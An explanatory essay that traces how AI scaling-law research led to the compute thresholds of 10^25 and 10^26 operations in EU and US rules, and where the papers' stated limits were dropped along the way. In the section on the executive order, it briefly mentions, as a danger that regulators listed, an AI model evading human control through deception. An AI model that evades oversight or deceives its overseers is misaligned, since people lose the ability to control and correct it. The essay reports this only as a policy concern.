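# From AI scaling laws to compute thresholds in law: which conditions were dropped and what that does to the thresholds

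## Scaling laws, compute thresholds and the argument that joins them

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates how well a language model predicts text to the size of the model, the amount of text it learns from and the computation used to train it. Researchers developed scaling laws to decide how to spend a training budget. A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set in a law or an executive order. If training a model takes more than that number, its developer has extra duties, such as notifying the authorities or testing the model for dangerous abilities. Officials set these thresholds to decide, sometimes before a model exists, which models deserve more scrutiny. The usual argument for the thresholds relies on scaling laws. It holds that more computation leads to better prediction, which leads to greater ability and then to greater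 danger.

### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model consists of parameters and an architecture. The parameters are a very large set of numbers, and the architecture is the fixed way a computer combines them with an input to get an output. Most research on scaling uses an architecture called the transformer. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of web pages containing 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 tokens per word.

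During training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. The training program then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

The loss measures how bad the model's predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers average this over a large body of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one tenth would have a loss of 2.30. A loss of zero would require predicting every token with certainty, which ordinary text does not allow because most sentences can continue in more than one way.

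### Counting the operations

One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, the unit in which chip makers quote speeds. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 processor, which has a rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second and performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

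There is a shortcut for the total, and Kaplan and colleagues derive it in a few lines. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters means running a calculation backward through the model, and that costs about twice as much, so four more. The sum is six operations per parameter per token. For a model with N parameters whose training runs through D tokens, training compute C is therefore

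C ≈ 6ND

Take Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained at the AI company DeepMind. It has 70 billion parameters, and its training ran through 1.4 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 operations

That would keep about 3,100 A100 processors busy for a week at their full rated speed, though real training runs fall well short of it. The other common way to estimate compute is to multiply the number of chips by their running time, rated speed and rate of use. The European Commission (2025) assumes a 50% rate of use in its worked examples of this method, in its guidelines for companies that offer general-purpose AI models.

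D counts every token that the model processes, including repeats. In one of the Commission's examples, the developer trained a model with 164 passes through 61 billion tokens of text, so D is 10 trillion.

Hoffmann and colleagues compared the 6ND shortcut with an itemised count for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and found that the itemised count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the shortcut. The gap is wider for Gopher, an older DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, where 6ND gives 5.0 × 10^23 and their more careful figure is 6.3 × 10^23. An error of about a quarter hardly matters to a researcher plotting results across many powers of ten, but it can matter to a company just under a legal threshold. The European Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a company that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith might really be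 at 1.17 × 10^25.

The 6ND shortcut also omits some computation. A transformer relates each token to others in the text before it, called the context, and the computation this takes grows with the length of the context. Kaplan and colleagues dropped this term because it was small for their models. They said it is small when the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model) is well above one twelfth of the context length. Most of their runs used a context of 1,024 tokens. By their formula, a model with a width of 8,000 and a context of 1,000 tokens does about 1% more computation than 6ND gives. If the same model had a context of 128,000 tokens throughout its training, the omitted computation would be more than the entire 6ND figure.

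The European Commission recommends the formula for some large, dense transformer language models ("dense" means that the model uses every parameter for every token), citing Kaplan and colleagues. A footnote defining "large" restates their condition, but compares context length with the number of parameters instead of the model's width. Models have billions of parameters and contexts rarely exceed a million tokens, so practically every modern language model meets the footnote's condition, and the paper's restriction is lost. The substitution looks like a mistake, but probably a harmless one, because developers may choose any method they judge accurate enough.

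Very different models can use the same amount of training compute, and a smaller model can use more than a larger one. In two of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens uses 7.5 × 10^22 operations, while a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens uses 1.3 × 10^23. Models trained with the same compute can also perform differently. Chinchilla and Gopher had about the same compute budget, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla, which was a quarter of the size and trained on more than four times the data, did better on a large range of tasks.

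### Why a power law looks straight

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor, wherever one starts. The area of a square is a familiar case: double the side and the area goes up fourfold, for a postage stamp and for a football field. For loss and compute the simplest form is

L = A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, A is a constant and the exponent α says how quickly the loss falls. In the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, α is about 0.05 for compute that a developer spends in the best way. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. The next tenfold increase takes 11% off what remains.

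On ordinary axes, this gives a curve that drops steeply and then seems to flatten. On logarithmic axes, each equal step represents a multiplication by ten. Every tenfold increase in compute reduces L by the same factor, so each step to the right lowers the line by the same distance, which makes it straight. Its equation is log L = log A − α log C, with slope −α.

Extending a scaling-law line from Chinchilla to 10^26 operations means extrapolating over a 170-fold increase in computation. The increase looks smaller on logarithmic axes, where each step is a factor of ten and the distance is a little over two steps.

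The simple form cannot hold forever, because some of the uncertainty in text cannot be removed. Researchers therefore often add a floor, L∞, and write L = L∞ + A × C^(−α), so that only the loss above the floor follows the straight line. They cannot observe the floor directly, so they estimate it in the same fit as the exponent. Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that an error in either estimate distorts the other. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the floor for their data at 1.69, which corresponds to giving the true next token a geometric mean probability of about 18%.

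Zhao also cautions against the word "law". The formulas describe regularities within one family of experiments, and they forecast well as long as the architecture, data mix, training procedure and testing method stay comparable across runs.

### Scope conditions

Social scientists call a restriction of this kind a scope condition, which Wikitheoria, an online collection of social-science theory, defines as a statement "establishing a provisional domain in which propositions are applicable". *Scope*, a chapter on research methods, opens with an example from physics, Hooke's law. Under this law, the spring in a luggage scale stretches in proportion to the load, so if 5 kilograms pull the hook down by one centimetre, 10 kilograms pull it down by two. The law holds only up to a certain load, and a weight as heavy as a motorcycle would permanently deform the spring.

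A conclusion can still be true when its scope condition has been forgotten. A stiff enough spring might keep stretching in proportion under the weight of a motorcycle, so someone who ignored the load limit would get the right answer. But the original measurements would not support that answer, and somebody would have to test the heavier load or explain why the rule should extend to it. Kaplan and colleagues also attached a condition to their main finding. They found that loss follows a power law in model size, data or compute as long as the other two are not the bottleneck.

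### From the curve to the legal line

A compute threshold attaches duties to models whose training took more than a set amount of computation. The two best-known thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 has "high impact capabilities" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models above 10^26 (Federal Register, 2023). AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

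Chinchilla's training compute was below the EU threshold by a factor of 17. The curve was fitted to models of that size and smaller, so it takes further argument to connect it to what a government should worry about. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, describe the connection as a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. The full argument has six premises, including the assumptions that allow a single fixed number to sort models.

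1. More training compute gives lower loss.
2. This holds at the sizes named in law, 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and not only at the sizes in the original experiments.
3. Lower loss means more capability. Loss is an average over all sorts of text, whereas a capability is success at something in particular, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software.
4. More capability means more danger.
5. The relation is the same across data, architectures, training methods and years, so that a given number of operations buys about the same thing for every developer.
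6. Training compute is the compute that matters, as opposed to, say, the operations that a finished model spends on working out an answer.

No law states the argument in this form, and hardly anyone would accept all six premises as they stand. Heim and Koessler certainly would not, since they say that none of the three correlations in their chain is perfect and call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". A chain of correlations can be much weaker than any of its links. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 (a figure invented for illustration) and compute affected danger only through loss and capability, the correlations would multiply in the simplest statistical model, and compute and danger would correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

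Even a strong correlation between compute and danger would not be enough to justify a particular threshold. It would show only that, of two models, the one with more compute tends to be more dangerous. A fixed threshold also requires that 10^25 operations mark roughly the same amount of danger regardless of who uses them and when, and the argument relies on premise 5 for this. If better training methods let developers reach the same loss with half the compute, the first four premises could all still hold, because more compute would still give lower loss, and lower loss might still mean more capability and more danger. But a model trained with 10^25 operations would be more capable than before, and models like those that used to be just above the threshold could now fall below it. Premise 6 is needed for a similar reason, because if developers can raise a model's abilities by using computation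 that the count leaves out, two models with the same official total may differ a lot in what they can do.

One could also defend a threshold without all six premises. Heim and Koessler want it only as an "initial filter" that selects models for closer examination, which would then determine the safeguards each model needs. Some of the merits they list have little to do with the shape of any scaling curve: developers can estimate training compute before training starts, outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, and because it tracks cost, it mostly spares small firms. This defence still needs some link between compute and danger, since a filter that picked models at random could also be easy to apply. How strong that link must be is easier to judge after testing the six premises.

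## What the scaling papers measured and the limits they stated

Premise 1 is that more training compute lowers loss, and premise 2 is that this remains true at 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The best-known evidence for both comes from two sets of experiments published in 2020 and 2022. The largest runs used to fit the formulas took less than a hundredth of the compute set as the EU threshold, and both groups of researchers stated where they thought their formulas might fail.

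### What the 2020 runs covered

Kaplan and colleagues, nearly all of them at OpenAI, trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. All the text came from WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well, up to October 2018. A standard run had 250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, or 131 billion tokens, nearly six passes through the collection. For the largest model, that works out to about 1.2 × 10^21 operations. The EU threshold is about 8,500 times as high, and the US threshold about 85,000 times.

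Within that range, the evidence for premise 1 is good. The compute trend covers eight powers of ten, and a power law fits the results clearly better than a logarithmic curve. Changing the ratio of the model's width to its depth by a factor of 40 has little effect on the loss. The models were trained only on WebText2, but as they grew they also got better at predicting books, Wikipedia and other web pages, though their loss on this text was higher by a small and nearly constant amount. Architecture does affect the loss, since LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, matched the transformers on tokens early in the context but fell behind on later ones.

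The compute law has an exponent of 0.050, which means that loss falls by 11% for every tenfold increase in compute. The law has three conditions: the model is the best size for its compute budget, there is enough text, and the batches are small. A batch is the set of tokens the training program processes before each adjustment of the parameters.

The condition on model size does not have to be met exactly. By the paper's formulas, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20% more compute to reach the same loss. The runs themselves did not meet the condition on batch size. Small batches save computation but require more sequential steps, which slows training. Kaplan and colleagues mostly used batches of half a million tokens, calculated how much compute each run would have needed with very small ones, and fitted the scaling law to the corrected figures. Without the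 correction, the exponent is 0.057. A legal compute threshold counts the operations a developer actually performs, which is not quite the same quantity as C in the scaling law, though this discrepancy is minor compared with the ones below.

### Six caveats

An appendix to the 2020 paper lists what its authors were unsure of.

1. They had no solid theory for any of the laws. Without one, they wrote, "it's difficult to determine in what circumstances they can be trusted".
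2. They were not especially confident in their formula for the best batch size at losses far outside the range they had explored. An error there would change how far developers can shorten training by running more chips side by side.
3. They had not looked closely at very small datasets, where their formula fitted poorly. Nor had they experimented with techniques that keep a model from merely memorising its text or that stretch a small dataset further. Better techniques might alter the results "quantitatively or qualitatively".
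4. Their count of operations left out the cost of long contexts, as the 6ND shortcut does.
5. They had tuned the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment of the parameters is, but they might have neglected some other setting with an important effect on scaling.
6. The best learning rate depends on the loss that a run is aiming for, and they had not tried higher rates for short runs.

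Training settings of the kind listed in the fifth and sixth items later turned out to account for part of the disagreement with the 2022 results. The missing theory is the serious problem for a threshold at 10^25, because a curve fitted to measurements doesn't show where it will stop holding. Someone who knows why a metal spring stretches, by contrast, can work out roughly when it will stop obeying Hooke's law. Theorists have since proposed several explanations for scaling laws, but Zhao cautioned in 2026 that such a law may summarise what happens without giving a complete causal mechanism.

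### Where two of the laws collide

Kaplan and colleagues also found that two of their own laws cannot both be true at large scale. The conflict comes from their rule for allocating compute, which puts most added compute into making the model larger. Under this rule, a model trained with ten times the compute is about 5.4 times as large but uses only about 1.9 times as much text.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" separately measured how the loss falls when only text is in short supply, and found it proportional to D^(−0.095), where D is the number of tokens. By that law, 1.9 times as much text lowers the best achievable loss by about 6%. The compute law predicts a fall of 11% for the increase in compute that goes with that much more text. Because the compute law's predicted loss falls faster, it eventually drops below the lowest loss that the data law allows.

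"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" puts the point where its compute and data trends cross at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for one day, so the crossing is at about 8.6 × 10^23 operations. A model at that point would have about a trillion parameters, train on about a trillion tokens of text and reach a loss of about 1.7. The paper describes these values as highly uncertain and allows a factor of ten in either direction, which puts the crossing between 8.6 × 10^22 and 8.6 × 10^24 operations, a range entirely below 10^25.

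The estimate of where the lines cross is sensitive to the amount of text that the recipe uses at one petaflop/s-day. The paper gives two values for this amount, 4 × 10^10 tokens in the derivation and 2 × 10^10 in a summary table. The lines cross near 10^4 petaflop/s-days with the smaller value and roughly ten times higher with the larger, near 10^5 petaflop/s-days, or about 9 × 10^24 operations.

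Anyone who relies on the 2020 compute law at 10^25 is therefore using it where its authors expected it to have broken down already. They did not conclude that models would stop improving there, though they did raise the possibility. They conjectured that the crossing might mark the point where a transformer has extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 a rough estimate of the floor under the loss. (Hoffmann and colleagues later estimated a floor of 1.69, but for different text with a different division into tokens, so the agreement may well be a coincidence.)

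A more mundane explanation has held up better. The collision is specific to this recipe, which uses so little text, and a developer can avoid it by using more. If text grows with the square root of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended two years later, the limit set by the data falls by about 10% for every tenfold increase in compute. That is almost as fast as the compute law falls, so the two lines run nearly parallel.

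### Chinchilla and the new recipe

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and the amount of training text, and they estimated the best split in three ways.

For the training-curve method, they trained each size of model four times, with runs of different lengths, and then found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 amounts of compute. For the fixed-budget method, they chose nine budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations and trained models of many sizes on each. The losses formed a valley, because a model that is too small cannot make full use of the text and one that is too large gets through too little of it. For the formula method, they fitted a single equation to the final losses of all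 these runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the lowest loss the formula allows. The term with N is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the term with D is the loss added by training on a limited number of tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Compute is not a variable in this equation. It comes in only through C ≈ 6ND, which is used to find the N and D that give the lowest loss for a given C. The same compute can therefore give different losses. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, which is 2.8% lower on about the same budget. That is a larger reduction than the 2.5% the formula gives for going from the 10^25 threshold to the 10^26 threshold, as worked out below. Premise 1 therefore needs its condition about the best size, at least when a developer misses that size by as much as DeepMind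 did with Gopher.

All three methods indicated that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 3.2 times as large and trained on about 3.2 times as much text. The group tested this on a small scale before relying on it. For 10^21 operations, the 2020 rule gave a best model size of 4.7 billion parameters, and the new one gave 2.9 billion. The group trained a model of roughly each size, and the smaller one ended with the lower loss.

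"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" also projects its recipe to budgets well beyond those it tested. By the training-curve method, a model with 280 billion parameters is the best choice at 9.9 × 10^24 operations, almost exactly the EU threshold, and needs 5.9 trillion tokens. A model with a trillion parameters is best at 1.27 × 10^26 operations, with 21.2 trillion tokens. The three methods' estimates diverge as models get larger. For 400 million parameters, the budgets range from 1.8 × 10^19 to 2.2 × 10^19. For a trillion, they range from 1.27 × 10^26 to 5.65 × 10^26, more than a fourfold difference.

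### Why the two recipes differed

Both groups trained transformers on web text and other English writing but gave quite different advice. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the difference to the learning rate, which training programs usually lower gradually during a run to improve the model. The 2020 group used one schedule for all run lengths, so a loss measured partway through a long run came from a model whose learning rate was still too high. This made training on less text look worse than it is, which contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. Many of the 2020 models also had under 100 million parameters, and trends among such small models do not extend cleanly to large ones.

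*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) summarises later work that found further causes. Porian and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the 2020 group's omission of the computation in the model's last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and optimiser settings that should have changed with scale. Pearce and Song attributed much of it to how the 2020 group counted parameters. The group left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, because the trend looked cleaner without them.

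Leaving out the embedding table changes a small model's parameter count far more than a large one's. The biggest model in the 2020 paper had 1.5 billion other parameters, and its embedding table would have added about 80 million, or 5%. One of the small models, with 2 layers and a width of 128, had about 390,000 parameters by the paper's count, and its embedding table held another 6.4 million. Leaving the table out shrinks that model to a seventeenth of its full size, which changes the slope of any line through the two models.

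Schaeffer and colleagues added the same constant to every parameter count in the Chinchilla data, or subtracted it, and refitted the formula. The exponent for model size ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, depending on the constant. Bookkeeping choices that hardly matter inside the measured range can therefore lead to large differences outside it, though this is not an objection to scaling laws as such.

### How far beyond the fits the thresholds lie

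The largest budget that Hoffmann and colleagues state for their fits is 3 × 10^21 operations, the highest of their nine fixed budgets. The EU threshold is about 3,300 times that, and the US threshold about 33,000 times. Hoffmann and colleagues do not give budgets for the training-curve runs, some of which may have been larger. If the largest model in the study, with 16 billion parameters, had also had the longest run, of 500 billion tokens, it would have used 4.8 × 10^22 operations. The EU threshold of 10^25 is about 200 times this generous upper limit.

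Chinchilla used roughly 200 times the largest fixed budget in the fits, and it performed as predicted. For example, it scored 67.6% on a test of 57 academic and professional subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. This successful extrapolation makes a further step of 17 times, to 10^25, look less reckless than the figure of 3,300 suggests. But the comparison only tests how to split a budget between model size and training text. Because both models had the same budget, it cannot show how fast the loss falls as the budget grows, which premise 2 depends on.

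Hoffmann and colleagues list as a limitation that they had only two comparable large runs, Chinchilla and Gopher, and no tests at intermediate sizes. They also assumed a power law even though their results bent away from one. When they fitted separate lines to the lowest, middle and highest thirds of the points along the frontier of best performance, the lines had different slopes. They left the bend out of their projections and noted that the best models at large compute budgets may be smaller than they had estimated.

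All the runs in the analysis also used less than one full pass over the training text, so they did not test the recipe on repeated text. The group applied the fixed-budget method to a different collection of web text and to computer code, and got nearly the same recipe. This suggests that the choice of text doesn't matter much for the split, but the group limited that conclusion to training without repetition. The proportions they report imply that their whole collection held roughly 2.4 trillion tokens, so training on the 5.9 trillion they recommend at 10^25 operations would mean going through it about two and a half times. A developer could gather more text instead, but would have to assume that the new text is as useful as the old.

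### Errors in the published fit

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found a further problem with the formula method. For *Chinchilla Scaling*, they wanted to repeat the fit but lacked the data, so they recovered it from a chart in the original paper. Each dot's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs this way and set aside 5 of them as outliers.

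The published constants fitted these points badly because of rounding and a mistake in the fitting program. The paper gives β as 0.28, but comments in its source files have 0.2849. With D around 10^11, rounding the exponent down inflates the data term by about 13%. The fitting program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made them so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. The 2022 group confirmed this mistake. It also explains why their stated margins of error were implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that margins like those would have required some 600,000 training runs.

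The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The old constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicted with the other two methods and with the 20 that the Chinchilla group used. The corrected ones imply about 20. But the uncertainty at large scale is much wider than the paper had suggested. At 10^26 operations and above, the refit is compatible with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. For a budget of exactly 10^26, that means a model of between about 650 billion and 2 trillion parameters.

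Schaeffer and colleagues then found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper differ by up to 15.2% from those implied by the model designs listed beside them. They refitted the formula with three different versions of the counts, and none of its five constants changed significantly. The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. They concluded that practitioners can still rely on Chinchilla, which seems right for dividing up a training budget. But they only reanalysed existing runs, so their result provides no new evidence on whether the formula holds at 10^25 FLOP.

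### What ten times the compute buys

The disagreement about the thresholds is clearest in the calculation for a developer who goes from 10^25 to 10^26 operations and divides each budget in the best way.

Under the 2020 law, the loss falls by the usual 11%.

Under the published Chinchilla constants, the best model trained with 10^25 FLOP of compute has about 117 billion parameters and is trained on 14 trillion tokens. Its loss is 1.845, which is the sum of a floor of 1.69, 0.070 for limited model size and 0.085 for limited training text. At 10^26 FLOP, the size and text terms shrink to 0.049 and 0.060, and the loss falls 2.5% to 1.799. The typical probability (geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct next token rises from 15.8% to 16.5%. With the corrected constants, the loss falls 1.7%.

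The same calculation at smaller budgets gives the following falls in loss:

| Tenfold increase in compute | 2020 law | Chinchilla, published constants | Chinchilla, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 to 10^20 | 11% | 13% | 13% |
| 10^21 to 10^22 | 11% | 8% | 7% |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 11% | 2.5% | 1.7% |

The formulas give close results in the top rows, where the researchers had measurements, and almost all of the disagreement is in the rows where they had none. They disagree there because the 2020 formula has no floor, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage for ever. Kaplan and colleagues knew that this could not be right, but they saw no sign of levelling off in their results and fitted a plain power law. In the Chinchilla formula, each tenfold increase removes about 30% of the loss above the floor. By 10^25,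 so little loss remains above the floor that removing 30% of it barely changes the total.

At the thresholds, the Chinchilla figures are more trustworthy than the 11%, which requires the 2020 law to hold past the point where it contradicts itself. But they are still imprecise this far from the data. Correcting the fitting program raised the estimated floor by about 0.12, while the entire predicted fall in loss from 10^25 to 10^26 is only 0.046.

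A 2% fall in loss may also matter a great deal. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance to the floor may be the more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it could greatly improve quality. Premise 3 covers whether loss predicts ability. On premise 2, the two papers give good reason to expect that more compute still lowers the loss at 10^25 and 10^26, but much less reason to believe any particular figure for how much.

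### Loss since 2022

Frontier developers have trained far larger models since then, but for most of that time they did not publish their losses. In late 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pre-training losses going back to GPT-3.5, the generation of models behind the first ChatGPT. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that the decision "took some consideration", because the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 paper and now chief science officer of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve.

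Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, uses two charts to show that loss falls over time at both companies. He also writes that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, so Anthropic evidently still finds it a useful guide. This is some evidence that progress on loss has not stalled.

The charts do not test the power law, because they plot loss against date rather than compute. Developers also changed their data, architectures and training methods over those years, so loss could keep falling even if extra compute alone were reducing it less than before. A member of the evaluation group METR, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, thinks that gains in compute efficiency, rather than more compute, account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Separating the two effects would require the losses of several models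 with known training compute above and below 10^25, all trained on the same data with the same methods.

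## How 10^26 operations entered US policy

Neither scaling paper proposed a legal threshold. The figure of 10^26 operations appeared in a white paper on AI regulation in July 2023 and in an executive order by President Biden three months later. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California, New York and Illinois have since written the same number into law.

### The white paper

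*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that governments should regulate "frontier AI", meaning foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The paper has 24 authors from universities, research institutes and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. According to a note on the first page, an author need not endorse every claim in it.

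The group wanted a legal definition that a developer could apply before training, since some of the duties they had in mind would start during development, before there was a finished model to test. But they knew of no rigorous way to predict which models would be dangerous, so they set out several options without recommending any. One was to cover every foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP". They used the same figure to describe a possible exemption, in which a regulator could excuse all models below "(say) 1E26 FLOP" so that small companies and academics would know that the rules did not apply to them.

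Exempting models below 10^26 operations means assuming that none of them has a reasonable probability of being dangerous. That is much harder to show than the assumption behind a trigger at 10^26, which is only that a model above the line might be dangerous. The paper supports the exemption mainly by noting that no broadly capable model up to mid-2023 appeared to have sufficiently dangerous abilities. That evidence could not cover models trained later with the same compute and better methods.

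Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the same number of operations would produce greater capabilities over time, so a model below the threshold would become more likely to be dangerous. They suggested lowering the threshold by a formula based on new models' test scores, much as US law adjusts sums of money for inflation. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year (a rate invented for illustration), a threshold of 10^26 in 2023 would have to fall to 1.25 × 10^25 by 2026 to catch models of the same ability. They also worried that someone could take a freely released model from just below the threshold and train it further. As a possible solution, they suggested minimal rules for releasing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute.

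Appendix B of the white paper reproduces scaling-law results from Kaplan and colleagues, under a caption about scaling reliably lowering the loss, and adds that Hoffmann and colleagues had updated the laws. The appendix concludes only that more compute has been an important cause of progress and that the most capable models will probably go on using a great deal of it. On premise 3, it warns that scaling laws can reliably predict loss, but loss is "an unreliable predictor of downstream performance on individual tasks". On some tasks larger models did worse than smaller ones, although further scaling reversed some of those results.

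Several caveats reached the policy literature. The white paper covers changes in training methods, data quality, and the gap between a model's loss and its abilities. It omits the condition that model size and the amount of training text must suit the compute budget, the conflict between the 2020 laws, and the departure from a straight line in the 2022 results. A policymaker who read only Appendix B would also not have learned how far 10^26 operations lay beyond the training runs used to derive the formulas.

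The claim that compute "empirically correlates with breadth and depth of capabilities" connects the evidence to the threshold. This correlation is a reason to set a threshold somewhere, but not to choose 10^26 over 10^25 or 10^27.

### What the executive order required

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, used the term "dual-use foundation model". Under the definition in the Federal Register, such a model has five features:

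- Its developer trained it on broad data.
- It generally uses self-supervision, which means learning from raw data without human labels, as a language model does when it predicts the next token.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It is useful in a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

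The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model with these abilities meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to stop users from taking advantage of them.

The order's examples closely resemble a list of four dangers in the white paper. The order includes all of them except personalised disinformation, and both texts describe a model escaping human control "through means of deception". The order's drafters had probably read the white paper or something very like it. The white paper is therefore a plausible source for 10^26 as well, though the overlap does not prove it.

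Section 4.2 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models or showing an intention to do so. These companies had to tell the government about:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they secured them
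- the results of red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities.

The section required companies to submit reports, but not to get permission before training a model or to meet a safety standard.

Most of this definition depends on what the finished model can do, so a company planning a training run could not yet check that part. The order therefore told the Commerce Department to define technical conditions for the models that companies had to report, and to update them regularly. "Until such technical conditions are defined", companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations".

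The order counts operations slightly differently from the way researchers do. It defines a floating-point operation as any "mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers, where assignment means storing a value. The 6ND shortcut counts only additions and multiplications, so a literal reading of the order would give a higher total for the same training run. The order also counts integer operations, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic.

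Companies also had to report large computing clusters, using a threshold based on speed rather than total operations. It applied to machines in one data centre, joined by fast connections, that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. That is the rated speed of about 320,000 of the A100 processors in Heim and Koessler's example. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

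The order also uses 10^26 operations as a threshold for cloud computing. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help in malicious cyber activity. Until the department defined those models, a model counted as having such capabilities if it needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster of the size just described. The reporting rule for developers uses compute to determine who must send information to the government, while the cloud rule uses it in place of a finding about what a model can do. The cloud rule therefore assumes more, because it requires compute to predict loss and loss to predict ability. A customer could also avoid the cluster condition by using a cluster half as fast for twice as long.

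### The biological threshold

For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the interim threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one. Training Chinchilla on text took almost six times as many operations as the biological threshold.

The lower threshold implies that the drafters thought the same number of operations was more worrying for some kinds of data than for others. Premise 5 of the simple argument for thresholds is that the kind of data makes no difference, so the drafters were more careful on this point. But the order contains no reason for choosing 10^23, and the drafters could not have found one in the 2020 and 2022 papers, because the scaling laws in those papers were fitted to text and computer code.

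The biological threshold is also hard to reconcile with the definition of a dual-use foundation model. A model trained mainly on biological sequences has hardly had "broad data", and it may also be too small. A model with 2 billion parameters would pass 10^23 operations after about 8.3 trillion tokens by the 6ND formula, yet it would fall far short of "tens of billions of parameters". The interim rule applies to "any model" above its thresholds, but the duty to report falls on companies developing potential dual-use foundation models, so a company with a small biological model could have argued that it had nothing to report.

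The state laws that later adopted 10^26 have no separate threshold for biological models. They apply only to foundation models designed for general use, so they don't cover a specialised biological model, however much compute its developer uses.

### The reasons on record

The order doesn't explain why it uses 10^26. The Associated Press story *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (KSL, September 2024) reports that the people who wrote the rules saw them as an imperfect starting point for separating the best systems of the day from a next generation that might be more powerful. No publicly available model then exceeded the threshold California was considering, which combined 10^26 operations with a minimum cost.

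The story quotes no federal official, so it is only indirect evidence of what the order's drafters had in mind. It also misdescribes the threshold as 10^26 operations *per second*. A machine that fast would be a million times as fast as the clusters that companies had to report.

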